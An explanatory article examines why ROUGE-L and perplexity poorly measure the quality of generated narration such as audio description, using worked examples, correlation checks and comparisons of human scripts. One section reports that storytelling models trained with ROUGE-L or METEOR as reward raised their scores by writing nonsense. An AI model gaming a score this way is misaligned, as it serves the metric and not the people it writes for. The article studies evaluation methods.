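# Why ROUGE-L and perplexity fail to measure the quality of generated narration

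## What is being scored: narration, reference scripts and quality

In automatic narration, a computer system writes text for a voice to speak over or about material such as a film, a research paper or a sequence of events. Researchers who compare these systems need to score the scripts, and their papers repeatedly use two automatic scores that are easy to compute. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that a generated script shares, in the same order, with a script written by a person. Perplexity measures how predictable a language model finds the text. Both scores came from outside narration research. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for judging summaries, and perplexity is essentially a measure of how well a language model fits a text.

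### Three kinds of narration

Audio description (AD) is a spoken account of what happens on screen, for blind and low-vision audiences. Describers write it to fit the gaps in the dialogue. Sterner, Lapata and colleagues (2026), in *REFRAMED*, stress that a describer has to decide what to mention and when. In their example, the last scene of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, Lisbeth arrives with a package for Mikael and sees him leave his apartment with Erika. The couple are small figures in the distance, but a listener who isn't told about them cannot understand why Lisbeth throws the package into a dumpster.

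A second kind of narration is the spoken track of a video about a research paper. In *Paper2Video*, Zhu, Lin and Shou (2025) built a system that turns a paper into a talk, with slides, a moving cursor, a synthetic voice and a script for that voice. They also collected 101 conference papers and the talks their authors had recorded. The average paper is nearly 29 pages long and the average talk lasts six and a quarter minutes, so a talk has to leave out most of its paper.

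A continued film script is narration only in a loose sense, since much of it is dialogue, but researchers score it in the same way. In *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation*, Cao, Yang and Wang (2026) cut 53 Chinese film scripts in half and asked two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-Max, to write the second halves from the first.

A narration's source is the material it is about and must be true to, such as a film, a paper or the first half of a script. A reference script is a human-written narration of the same source, such as a professional AD track, the author's own talk or the real second half of the script. The generated script is the text being tested. Source and reference are easy to confuse because many papers call the reference the "ground truth". Mondal, Baghirov and Boyd-Graber (2026) separate the two in *Helping Figures Tell their Story!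 Paper-Grounded Video Generation Explaining Complex Scientific Figures*. They check facts only against the source paper and its figure, and use the human presenter's narration to judge order, coverage and takeaway, since one figure can have several faithful explanations.

A reference may also contain information the system could not have known. For *Movie101v2*, a collection of narrated Chinese films, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether 1,000 short clips contained enough information to write the reference narration. Often the clips did not, because the human describer had drawn on the earlier plot and on knowledge of the characters. Script continuation is the extreme case, because the first half of a film does not determine how it ends.

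### What makes a narration good

Sterner and colleagues print two professional scripts and two generated ones for a twelve-second gap in *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*. A new teacher, Mad-Eye Moody, has just arrived at a feast. The American describer writes that he scans the room and then zooms in on Harry with his bulging eye. The British describer mentions his scarred face, his metal boot and a false eye that lingers on Harry. In Qwen 3.5's script, the new professor shakes hands with the headmaster and takes a seat beside another teacher, though he never sits down in the film. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's script wrongly calls the figure in the hall Filch.

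Those two mistakes are failures of faithfulness, which requires the source to support everything a narration states. Both generated scripts also fail in the choice of what to mention, because they omit Moody's interest in Harry, which foreshadows that Moody is a villain in disguise. Correcting the name and removing the seat would not fix that omission. The narration must also fit the time available. Professional describers in this collection speak at about 200 words a minute, so the gap holds roughly 40 words, and an 80-word description would not fit, however accurate and well chosen. The professionals used 34 and 35 words, and the models used between 21 and 26.

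Other properties, such as coherence, can be judged only over a longer passage. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (Yang and Jin, 2024) defines coherence as good structure and logical connection among sentences and plot. In AD, much of this depends on how characters are named. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026), professional describers marked errors in AI-written scripts for films in Italian and German. References to characters were one of the two main weaknesses, partly because the naming was inconsistent. The other was misrepresented or invented events.

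Style depends on the genre. *AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark for describing university lectures to blind students, penalises phrases such as "the slide shows" and asks the describer to name what the lecturer points at rather than mention the pointing. Listeners also differ in what they find useful. According to *ADx3* (2026), some blind and low-vision viewers want short descriptions without repetition, while others want more detail, such as what an actor looks like. No single script serves both groups equally well.

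In *DramaBench*, Ma, Huang and Lin (2025) had eight models continue 1,103 short drama scripts and measured six properties of the results. The properties were almost uncorrelated, with correlations averaging about 0.02 in absolute value. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for its handling of conflict and last for emotional depth. Some of this independence arises because almost no script contained a format error, and a property that hardly varies cannot correlate with anything. Qwen3-Max, one of the eight models, also produced most of the labels, and human annotators agreed substantially with it on only three of the five properties it labelled. Still, the result fits the recommendation of Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, to use separate metrics for separate attributes rather than one benchmark of "narrative quality".

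### Two scores and five premises

ROUGE-L is a reference-based score, so it cannot be computed without a human script. Perplexity is usually reference-free and needs only the generated text and a language model, although papers often list it beside ROUGE-L. *PPTAgent* (Zheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic slide-making, puts the two in neighbouring columns under the heading of existing metrics. Perplexity can also be used to test a model on human-written text. Yue and colleagues computed how predictable human-written narrations were to a video model, but this does not score the scripts the model generates.

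In their usual form neither score takes any information from the source. The film or paper affects ROUGE-L only through whatever the human writer chose to say about it, and it does not affect perplexity at all. To treat the two numbers as measures of quality, one therefore needs an argument, and it has five premises:

1. The human script is good.
2. Any other good script for the same source resembles it.
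3. Shared word sequences measure that resemblance.
4. Good narration is predictable to a language model.
5. Whatever makes narration bad makes it less predictable.

Premises 1 to 3 would justify ROUGE-L, and premises 4 and 5 would justify perplexity. The following sections test each premise in turn. The premises don't have to hold for every script, because if they hold for most, averages over many scripts may still be informative.

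Researchers do rely on them. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, say reference-based scoring assumes that more similarity means better output. *REGen* (2025), which generates narration for documentary teasers, takes the highest ROUGE scores as a sign that its scripts are closest to the real ones. Being closest makes them better only if premises 1 and 2 hold. The quality of the human script is also open to question. Zhu and colleagues gave a video model a multiple-choice quiz on each research paper after it "watched" a talk. The model scored 10% higher with the generated talks than with the human presenters' talks. The quiz tests slides and speech together, and only for information, but the result gives some reason not to treat the human version as the upper limit on quality.

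The published claims for perplexity are modest. Zheng and colleagues take a lower value to indicate more fluent text, and *Enhancing Presentation Slide Generation by LLMs with a Multi-Staged End-to-End Approach* (2024) adds grammatical correctness. Fluency is only one aspect of quality, so treating perplexity as a measure of overall quality also requires premise 5, which is a strong assumption. For example, perplexity doesn't detect the error in "He walks to the window" when the man on screen walks to the door, because the sentence is equally predictable either way.

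### How to check a score

A score is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, defines validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing of interest. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) borrows its framework from educational testing and distinguishes validity from reliability, the consistency of a score under repetition. ROUGE-L always gives the same score for the same two texts, but this consistency doesn't establish what the score measures.

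Researchers usually test a metric's validity by comparing its scores with ratings by people, often using a rank correlation. They order the same items once by the metric and once by the ratings, then compare positions. When there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two positions. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1.

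The slide-making results of Zheng and colleagues are a convenient worked example. They cover seven combinations of system and language model, with content rated by GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System and language model | Content rating | ROUGE-L | Perplexity (lower ranks higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPTAgent, Qwen2.5 | 3.28 (1st) | 14.25 (2nd) | 496.62 (6th) |
| PPTAgent, GPT-4o | 3.25 (2nd) | 10.17 (7th) | 721.54 (7th) |
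| PPTAgent, Qwen2-VL | 3.13 (3rd) | 13.03 (5th) | 265.08 (5th) |
| DocPres, GPT-4o | 2.98 (4th) | 13.28 (3rd) | 76.42 (3rd) |
| DocPres, Qwen2.5 | 2.96 (5th) | 13.09 (4th) | 100.4 (4th) |
| KCTV, Qwen2.5 | 2.55 (6th) | 16.76 (1st) | 41.41 (1st) |
| KCTV, GPT-4o | 2.49 (7th) | 10.27 (6th) | 68.48 (2nd) |

For ROUGE-L, the squared differences add up to 58, so ρ is −0.04, which indicates no relation. For perplexity, they add up to 106, so ρ is −0.89, which is close to a full reversal. These figures come from only seven items, three of which are variants of one system. Slides also consist of fragments, which raise perplexity for reasons that would not apply to a spoken script.

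A correlation also depends on who does the rating. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026) compares an automatic measure of audio overlaps in AD with human ratings of the sound. Among sighted raters the correlation was −0.47, so more overlap went with worse ratings. Among blind and low-vision participants, who answered a broader question about audio quality, it was +0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. Noise in the ratings also limits the correlation. Xiao and colleagues point out that it cannot exceed the square root of the metric's reliability multiplied by that of the human ratings. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.64, even an error-free metric can reach only 0.8.

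A metric's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the description that people preferred also has the better score. Random guessing would get 50%. In the human study for *StoryTeller* (2026), a system for long-form AD, three annotators watched each clip and either chose one of two descriptions, called a tie, or rejected both. Ties and double rejections express no preference, so the accuracy depends on how the researcher handles them. The seven rows above form 21 pairs. Using GPT-4o's ratings in place of people's, ROUGE-L gets 10 of them right and perplexity gets 3.

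Ranking systems differs from ranking single texts because a researcher averages each system's scores over many scripts, which cancels much of the noise. Cao and colleagues found a mean ROUGE-L of 0.2230 for Qwen-Max and 0.2114 for GPT-5.2 over 144 matched pairs of continuations. The gap is small but statistically clear, though the differences vary enough from pair to pair that GPT-5.2 should still score higher in roughly one pair out of three. An LLM judge, a language model that rates texts, ranked the two systems in the opposite order, with 44.79 points out of 100 for GPT-5.2 and 25.72 for Qwen-Max. The judge rated overall similarity to the original second half, so the conflict is between two measures of resemblance and bears more on premise 3 than on which model writes better.

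Studies of metrics do not always make clear whether they tested a metric's ability to compare systems or to compare individual texts. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compares three correlation coefficients, each with four ways of grouping the texts, so one metric and one set of ratings can produce twelve different correlations. Oliva and colleagues report that ROUGE was originally validated at the level of systems, which does not establish that the score can pick the better of two scripts for the same gap in a film.

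## ROUGE-L and the metrics that compare meaning

Premise 3 is that shared word sequences measure how closely a generated script resembles the reference. Even if premises 1 and 2 hold, ROUGE-L fails if it measures this resemblance badly. A few one-sentence scripts show that it does, and experiments with stories show related faults in longer texts. Researchers have responded with metrics that compare meaning. Some match words by their vectors, and others give both scripts to a large language model.

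### Computing ROUGE-L

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting any number of its words and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest one that both contain, and its words need not be next to each other. Lin and Och's *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* applied the idea to translation in 2004, the year ROUGE appeared. In one of its examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the machine translation is "police kill the gunman". Their longest common subsequence is "police the gunman", so its length, L, is 3.

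A program can find L without listing every subsequence. It uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. The program fills in a table with a row for each word of the reference and a column for each word of the generated text. Each cell holds L for the two texts up to that point. Where the row's word and the column's word are the same, the program adds 1 to the value diagonally up and to the left. Where they differ, it copies the larger of the value above and the value to the left. Anything outside the table counts as 0. For another of Lin and Och's candidates, "the gunman police killed", the table looks like this:

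| | the | gunman | police | killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **police** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **killed** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **gunman** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives L = 2. All four words occur in both texts, but the program can count only "the gunman" or "police killed", because the two phrases come in opposite orders.

Let the generated script have m words and the reference n words. Precision is L/m, the share of the generated script that matches. Recall is L/n, the share of the reference that the generated script recovers. ROUGE-L in its usual form is the balanced F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

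ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

"Police kill the gunman" therefore scores 6/8, or 0.75, and "The gunman kill police" scores 4/8, or 0.50. Lin and Och presented this difference as an advantage over BLEU, an older translation metric that counts the short word sequences two texts share. When BLEU counts single words and pairs, it gives both candidates the same score, although the second reverses who killed whom.

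Several variants of ROUGE-L give different scores for the same two texts. Lin and Och's general formula includes a weight that can favour recall over precision, and some researchers report recall alone. Optional stemming reduces words to a common root before the comparison, so "kill" matches "killed" and the first score above rises from 0.75 to 1.00.

The score also depends on how sentence boundaries are handled. The formula above treats each text as one long sequence. Lin's version for summaries instead takes the reference one sentence at a time and pools the words that each sentence shares with any sentence of the generated text. If the reference is "Anna burns the letter. Tom arrives." and the generated script has the same two sentences in the opposite order, L over the whole text is 4 and the score is 0.67, but the sentence-by-sentence version gives 1.00. That leniency may be harmless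 for a news summary, but in a film it matters whether Tom arrives before or after the letter is gone. A ROUGE-L of 0.22 reported without its settings is hard to compare with a score from another paper, because any of these choices could differ.

### Anna's letter

Suppose a describer has written this ten-word reference for a short gap in a film: "Anna takes the letter from the drawer and burns it." In the scene, Anna does burn the letter, and she is standing by a window. The table below gives ROUGE-L for five possible scripts.

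| Script | True? | Words | L | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna takes the letter from the drawer and reads it | No | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Anna takes the letter from the drawer and burns it by the window | Yes | 13 | 10 | 0.87 |
| the from the and it | Meaningless | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Anna burns the letter | Yes | 4 | 3 | 0.43 |
| She pulls an envelope out of the desk and sets fire to it | Yes | 13 | 3 | 0.26 |

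The false script ranks first. A listener who hears it will believe the letter still exists and Anna knows what is in it, which could spoil the rest of the film. The last script conveys nearly everything the reference does but scores 6/23. Its only matches are "the", "and" and "it", which would match in almost any sentence.

The formula gives every word the same weight. Replacing "burns" with "reads" lowers the score by 0.10, and so does replacing "takes" with "lifts", even though the second change doesn't affect anything important. Extra words also lower the score, even when they are true. The second script contains the whole reference and adds where Anna is standing, but those three extra words make it score lower than the false script.

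*Excision Score* (2025) describes a similar fault in the evaluation of edited documents. According to the paper, revisions usually change only a small part of a document, so measures such as BLEU mostly register the unchanged text and report high similarity between revisions that people would consider quite different. The paper's remedy is to find the longest common subsequence, which ROUGE-L rewards, and remove it before comparing the rest. Applied loosely to the Anna example, this would leave "burns" and "reads", which have nothing in common. However, the method needs an earlier document that both versions revise, and a film describer and a narration system have no common draft.

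More conventional adjustments don't help in Anna's case either. Lin and Och noticed that ROUGE-L ignores gaps, so four matching words in a row count no more than four scattered ones. Their weighted version, ROUGE-W, gives extra credit for unbroken runs. With the weighting from their example, the false script would score about 0.81 and the paraphrase 0.15. METEOR, which credits word stems and synonyms, can recognize some paraphrases. But "envelope" isn't a synonym of "letter", and a list of single-word synonyms will miss the phrase "sets fire to".

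A narration system rarely produces nine of a describer's ten words, so errors like the one in the false script are uncommon. In ordinary use, both scripts being compared may look more like the last row of the table, with only a handful of matches, mostly function words. The difference between their scores then depends heavily on whether one of them happens to use "the" where the reference does.

### Length and scattered words

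The longest common subsequence cannot be longer than the shorter text, so the ROUGE-L F1 score cannot exceed twice the shorter length divided by the sum of the two lengths. This matters if a researcher has no recording of a human talk and uses the paper as the reference. A talk of six or seven minutes has roughly 1,000 words, and the paper might have 9,000. Even if the talk copies 1,000 words from the paper in order, its score is 2,000/10,000, or 0.20. Its precision would be 1.00 and its recall 0.11, so the result depends heavily on which variant is used. A score of 0.15 would be three quarters of the possible maximum, although it looks poor beside a 0.30 from two scripts of equal length.

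The ceiling also affects ordinary audio description. In the *Goblet of Fire* example, the shortest generated script had 21 words and the longer professional one had 35. A 21-word script can score at most 0.75 against that reference, whatever its wording. Brevity is a real flaw there, because the gap had room for more. But the penalty would be the same if a describer had deliberately kept the script short to leave room for a line of music.

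Long texts also score above zero on ROUGE-L even when their content is unrelated, because they share common words. Roughly one word in twenty in English prose is "the", so two unrelated scripts of 1,000 words will share a subsequence of about fifty occurrences of "the", which gives a score of 0.05. Words such as "and", "a", "of" and "to" raise the score further wherever they fall in the same order in both scripts.

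Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *STORIUM*, tested a version of the language model GPT-2 on a website where players take turns writing a story together. Players could request a continuation from the model, edit it freely and publish the result. The researchers wanted to judge the model by how much of its text survived the editing. They decided against ROUGE-L precision, the share of generated words that reappear in order in the published version, because on long texts it often favours long strings of scattered stopwords (common function words such as "the" and "of") over unbroken passages that a player has plainly kept. They do not report how often this happened.

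USER looks for the longest unbroken passage shared by the original and edited versions of an entry, then repeats the search in the text on either side. A passage counts only if it contains at least one word that is not a stopword. The paper that introduced USER also reports ROUGE-L with all stopwords removed. Under one setting of the model, the average score over 174 edited entries was 28.6 out of 100 for this version of ROUGE-L and 15.6 for USER. The two metrics still correlated at 0.95, and they tracked the players' ratings about equally well. The evidence therefore counts against plain ROUGE-L on long texts, but it does not show that ROUGE-L without stopwords ranks texts any worse than USER does.

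That experiment also included real copying, because each published entry began as the model's own text. A film describer has never seen the generated script, so scattered function words probably make up a larger share of the matches, and removing them may leave very little. Without stopwords, the Anna reference becomes "Anna takes letter drawer burns". The false script then scores 0.80 and the paraphrase 0, so the false script's lead grows from 0.64 to 0.80.

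### Training a system to maximise overlap

If a score measures quality, a system trained to raise it should write better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *No Metrics Are Perfect* using visual storytelling, in which a system writes a short story about five photos from an album, usually with one sentence per photo. They used a public collection of Flickr albums, each paired with five human-written stories.

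They first trained a model to predict the words of human stories, then continued with reinforcement learning. The model writes a story, a program scores it against the human ones, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Each run used a different metric as the reward. The table shows the results for METEOR, ROUGE-L, and a run that learned its reward from human stories instead of using a fixed formula.

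| Training | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| Reward: METEOR | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 |

Both models raised the score they trained on, and both wrote nonsense. The METEOR model began one story with a sensible phrase about having a great time and soon wrote "They were to be a of the." The ROUGE-L model repeated "we the was a . and to the ." Its output has the highest ROUGE-L in the table, above every model that wrote readable stories. As in the third row of the Anna table, the output scores well because a string of very common words in a common order will contain a long subsequence of almost any reference.

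A coherent story can also get a low score. Wang and colleagues print a simple, repetitive but coherent story about a good meal at a restaurant. It scored zero on a version of BLEU that requires matching three-word sequences, because it shared none with the human story for the same photos, which was about chicken, greens and fruit. When people compared stories from the learned reward with stories from ordinary training, they found the learned-reward stories more relevant to the photos in 62% of cases and the others more relevant in 25%. ROUGE-L scored the learned-reward stories 0.2 points lower.

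The experiment shows only that text can score high on ROUGE-L without meaning anything. Nobody would publish the gibberish as narration, and most researchers use ROUGE-L to report results rather than to train models. The models were also small by today's standards, and a current language model optimised for the same score might raise it in a less obvious way. Developers commonly optimise for overlap in a milder form, for example by trying twenty prompts and keeping the one with the best ROUGE-L.

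Reporting several overlap scores would have exposed the nonsense, since CIDEr fell to 0 when ROUGE-L rose. It would help much less with the false Anna script, which shares eight consecutive words with the reference and would score well on most of these metrics.

### BERTScore: matching words by their vectors

BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, drops the requirement that matching words have the same spelling. It works in four steps.

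1. A program splits both scripts into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. A pretrained language model such as BERT converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "fire" in "sets fire to it" gets a different one from "fire" in "they fire the manager".
3. The program compares every token of one script with every token of the other by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The result is close to 1 when the vectors point the same way.
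4. For each token of the reference, the program keeps only the best match in the generated script. The average of these values is recall. The same procedure from the generated script's side gives precision, and the final score is usually the balanced F-score of the two.

Written out for recall, with x for the vectors of the reference's n tokens and y for those of the generated script:

Recall = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

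The tokens don't have to appear in the same order, and several tokens may match the same one. Word order affects the score only through the vectors, which reflect each token's context.

This is a clear improvement for the true paraphrase. "Letter" can match "envelope", "drawer" can match "desk", "Anna" can partly match "She", and "burns" should match "fire" fairly closely. ROUGE-L gave no credit for any of these four pairs.

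The false script also benefits. Nine of its ten words appear in the reference in almost the same context, so their similarities will be close to 1. Suppose they are exactly 1 and that "burns" and "reads" have a similarity of 0.6, which is plausible because both are present-tense verbs with the same subject and object. The score is then (9 × 1 + 0.6)/10, or 0.96. Even if "burns" and "reads" had a similarity of 0, the score would be 0.90. The paraphrase would need an average word similarity above 0.96 to beat the false script, and pairs such as "letter" and "envelope" are unlikely to reach that. BERTScore will therefore probably still rank the false script first, although by a smaller margin than ROUGE-L does.

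Raw BERTScore values often cluster in the upper part of the scale, so its developers offer a rescaling that spreads them out. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change which of two scripts ranks higher.

*Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) examines which tokens ROUGE and BERTScore match between a summary and a reference, and whether those matches reflect shared information. It concludes that they largely do not. The scores are better understood as measuring how far two summaries discuss the same topics, and the paper presents evidence that many other summary metrics have the same limitation. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) instead proposes turning the reference into questions and checking whether the summary answers them. A question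 such as "What does Anna do with the letter?" would distinguish the false script from the paraphrase.

Deutsch and Roth studied summaries, but the distinction may matter even more for narration. Two systems that describe the same twelve seconds of film will nearly always be on the same topic, with the same people in the same room. A metric that tracks topic can detect a script that belongs to another scene, but it is much less useful for judging which of two scripts for the same scene is right.

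Recall@k/N, an AD metric, uses BERTScore in a way that partly avoids this weakness. A program compares a generated description with N neighbouring descriptions from the human track and checks whether the correct one is among the k most similar. The neighbours come from the same stretch of film, so a shared topic is not enough to pick out the right one. *AutoAD III* (Han, Bain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system with the best scores in its comparison found the correct description among five in only 31.2% of cases, where guessing would succeed in 20%. The false Anna script would still pass the test easily, because neighbouring descriptions are unlikely to mention a letter and a drawer in nearly the same words.

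### Giving both scripts to a language model

A large language model can assess whether two scripts describe the same event without pairing up their words. The developer writes a prompt containing both texts and scoring instructions, and the model returns a number. The instructions determine what that number measures, and three sets used for film narration differ a good deal.

Han and colleagues call their version LLM-AD-Eval. Its prompt gives the model the human description as the correct one and the generated description as a prediction. The model is told to focus mainly on actions, objects and interactions, to check for specific detail, and to accept synonyms and paraphrases. It must reply with a single whole number. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 5, but the published prompt allows 0 to 5, which is another reason to check the settings before comparing results.

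The prompt also tells the model to accept pronouns in place of names, and even different character names. The score therefore doesn't drop when "she" replaces "Anna". It also doesn't drop for "Maria takes the letter from the drawer and burns it", although a listener would think the wrong woman had burned it. Han and colleagues left names out on purpose because they check them with a separate metric, CRITIC, so anyone who reports LLM-AD-Eval alone has not checked the names. To compute CRITIC, a program adds the film's cast list to the start of both the generated script and the reference, then uses a coreference model to work out which character each pronoun refers to. The score for each description is the number of characters that both versions mention divided by the number that either mentions. "Maria" would get 0 for this sentence, and "she" would get 1 if an earlier description had made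 clear that the woman is Anna.

Yue and colleagues divided the comparison differently for *Movie101v2*. Their L1 score covers visible facts, with one rating from 0 to 5 for the environment (scenes, objects and events) and another for characters, including their names, actions and emotions. Their L2 score, also from 0 to 5, covers only the plot. For L2, they prompt the model to ignore wording and visual detail and consider whether the generated narration would help a visually impaired person understand the plot correctly.

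Separate scores give more information than one number would. In additional tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rater, GPT-4V had the best score of six systems on the English narrations for describing what was visible (L1), with 31.4 out of 100 after rescaling. It came fifth for conveying the story (L2), with 35.4 against a best score of 40.3.

Both metrics compare one passage at a time, which is a problem when information can reasonably go in either of two gaps. If the human describer mentions the burning in the first gap and the system mentions it in the second, a gap-by-gap comparison would count an omission in the first and an unsupported event in the second. *More than a Moment* (Khandelwal, Xie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with StoryRecall, which joins all the generated descriptions for a video into one text and does the same with the human descriptions. A language model then scores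 from 1 to 5 how much of the human version's visual content the generated version conveys. Paraphrase and reordering are acceptable as long as the core story is preserved.

A metric that takes a wider view can reverse a ranking. On a set of film clips, Han and colleagues' system has a CIDEr score of 25.0, against 13.2 for Khandelwal and colleagues' system. On StoryRecall, Han and colleagues' system scores lower, at 2.11 against 2.63. Khandelwal and colleagues also designed StoryRecall, so their result needs support from independent tests. But the reversal is large enough to show that the choice of metric can determine which system looks better.

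StoryRecall measures only recall, and its developers state that it does not penalize extra information. A script in which Anna takes the letter, reads it aloud, hides a gun in the drawer and then burns the letter could receive full marks. Khandelwal and colleagues guard against padding with a second set of measures, which count how often a description repeats one of the next three. One of these is word overlap between neighbouring descriptions, with stopwords removed. Their system had 5.2% overlap, close to the 3.7% in human tracks, while an earlier system had 19.1%. Word overlap is better suited to detecting repetition than to judging quality, because it directly measures repeated wording, but it does not detect invented details such as the gun.

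No one has published scores for Anna's scripts, so these predictions are based on the metrics' instructions. The paraphrase should score highly on LLM-AD-Eval, because every action and object in it has a counterpart in the reference. The false script's score is harder to predict, but a rater could reasonably give it 3 or 4 out of 5, because it has the right person, the right objects and one of the two actions. On L1, it would probably keep full marks for the environment and lose some for the character's actions. L2 should separate the scripts most clearly, because a burnt letter and a read letter lead to different stories. The false script should score lower on StoryRecall for omitting the burning, unless the system mentions it elsewhere in the sequence.

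These expectations depend on the rater reading well, and raters differ. Han and colleagues scored two of their systems with both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small open model, Llama 2 7B. Before an extra stage of training, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the first system slightly higher, 2.13 to 2.05, and Llama 2 scored the second higher, 2.85 to 2.66. The second system writes its descriptions with Llama 2, so models may favour text from their own family, but the differences are small and could be due to chance. Yue and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly favoured GPT-4V's English narrations and Llama 3.1 did not. They used open models for their main results because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model, making old scores impossible to reproduce. All these raters are now old, and newer models may agree with each other more. Even so, the two sets of scores from Han and colleagues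 show that a 2.9 from one rater and a 2.2 from another are not on the same scale.

ROUGE-L crudely penalises a script for being longer than the reference. The three comparisons described here do not, and LLM-AD-Eval's prompt encourages comprehensive detail, so a description far too long for its gap could score very well. Researchers who use these metrics need a separate check on word count, which is easy to add.

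Language model comparison is still the best repair for premise 3 among the metrics considered here, because it can match differently worded sentences that report the same event. But it still depends on the reference. Yue and colleagues introduced L1 and L2 partly because human describers know things about a film that a system working from one clip does not. Yet the L1 prompt still tests how much of the human narration's content the generated narration covers. Suppose another describer had written, "Anna's hands shake as she holds a match to the letter." The sentence is true and arguably more useful to a listener, but it would lose marks against the original reference for leaving out the drawer and gain none for mentioning the shaking hands.

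## How far two good human scripts for the same film differ

The describer who mentions Anna's shaking hands is fictional, but some real films have two human scripts because companies in different countries wrote their own audio descriptions. Comparing these scripts tests premise 2, that any other good script for the same source resembles the reference. Premise 1, that the reference script is good, needs different evidence, some of which concerns how researchers transcribed the narration rather than how describers wrote it.

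### Matching two tracks by time

*What You See is What You Ask* (Kala, Khandelwal and Tapaswi, 2025) compares two independently narrated tracks for each of 17 films. The tracks came from AudioVault, a non-profit archive of described soundtracks. Each track mixes description with dialogue, music and sound effects, so matching the descriptions took several steps.

1. Speech recognition software transcribed both tracks and recorded when each sentence was spoken.
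2. A language model labelled every sentence as dialogue or description.
3. A program lined up the two transcripts by their dialogue, which is the same in both. From this it worked out how to convert a time in one track into a time in the other.
4. For each description in one track, the program marked the corresponding stretch of the other track, added a second at each end, and looked for descriptions there.
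5. It divided the time that the stretch and a description shared by the length of the shorter of the two. If a six-second stretch and a four-second description share three seconds, the overlap is 75%. Pairs above a threshold, normally 50%, counted as matched.

The program then repeated the search in the other direction. At the normal threshold, it matched 60.7% of the descriptions. At a threshold of 1%, where a slight overlap in time counts as a match, 25 to 30% still had no counterpart. The usual test gives a system a short clip cut to the moment when the reference description is spoken and requires it to describe the clip, even though another professional said nothing during at least a quarter of those moments.

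Some of the unmatched descriptions may have a counterpart in the other script at a different time. In *REFRAMED*, Sterner and colleagues compared when events happen on screen with when describers mention them. On average, the description came 0.8 seconds before the event, with a standard deviation of 2.4 seconds. Two describers could easily mention the same event several seconds apart, so a margin of one second would miss the match. False matches are also possible, because two descriptions can occupy the same seconds and be unrelated.

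Kala and colleagues used CIDEr to compare the wording of matched descriptions. This score counts the sequences of one to four words in each text, gives rare sequences more weight, and measures how well the weighted counts agree. The maximum on the scale used here is 1,000. The matched pairs averaged 37.3, and 26.6% scored zero. The median was 3.1, so a minority of pairs with very similar wording must be raising the average. As the matching threshold rose, CIDEr stayed about level and then fell slightly, so loose timing does not explain the low scores.

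For comparison, Han and colleagues' system scored 25.0 on a larger set of films from the same collection. The twelve-point gap is only a rough measure, because the films differ and the system was told exactly which moments to describe. Still, it is a small gap between a professional describer and a 2024 system whose scripts do far worse in other tests.

### Other words or other details

Two descriptions can have a low overlap score because they describe the same thing in different words or because they describe different things. To separate these cases, Kala and colleagues also measured how similar each pair was in meaning, using vectors from the language model BERT. They split the pairs at the median of each measure, which gives four groups. The table shows an example from each group, with its ROUGE-L score calculated using the formula from the previous section.

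| Meaning | Words | Share of pairs | Example | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More similar | More similar | 33.8% | "The asset emerges behind them" / "The asset appears behind them" | 0.80 |
| More similar | Less similar | 16.3% | "The riders dismount from their horses" / "The patrol rides through and dismounts" | 0.17 |
| Less similar | More similar | 16.1% | "A barn looms" / "The DeLorean speeds into a large rickety looking barn" | 0.33 |
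| Less similar | Less similar | 33.8% | "Red globe-shaped Japanese lanterns hang above the water" / "Quaid crosses a footbridge and makes his way through the crowds" | 0.11 |

The riders and the patrol are the same people doing the same thing, yet this pair has half the ROUGE-L score of the barn pair, in which one describer mentions a building and the other a car. A metric that compares meaning should score the riders and patrol pair higher than the barn pair.

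A metric that compares meaning cannot do the same for the lanterns and the footbridge. Both descriptions are presumably true, and both describers thought their own detail worth the time, but the two have no content in common. Like the sentence about Anna's shaking hands, either one would lose marks against the other. Premise 2 fails here because the describers chose different details, however they worded them.

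How often it fails is harder to say. Kala and colleagues interpret the 33.8% in the last row as pairs that describe different details, but that figure depends on their splitting each measure at its median, which puts half of the pairs in the lower group however similar they are. If the two measures were unrelated, each of the four groups would hold 25%. Even if describers had agreed much more closely, a third of the pairs might still have landed in the last row. The figures for unmatched descriptions and for zero scores do not depend on the medians, so they are firmer evidence of disagreement.

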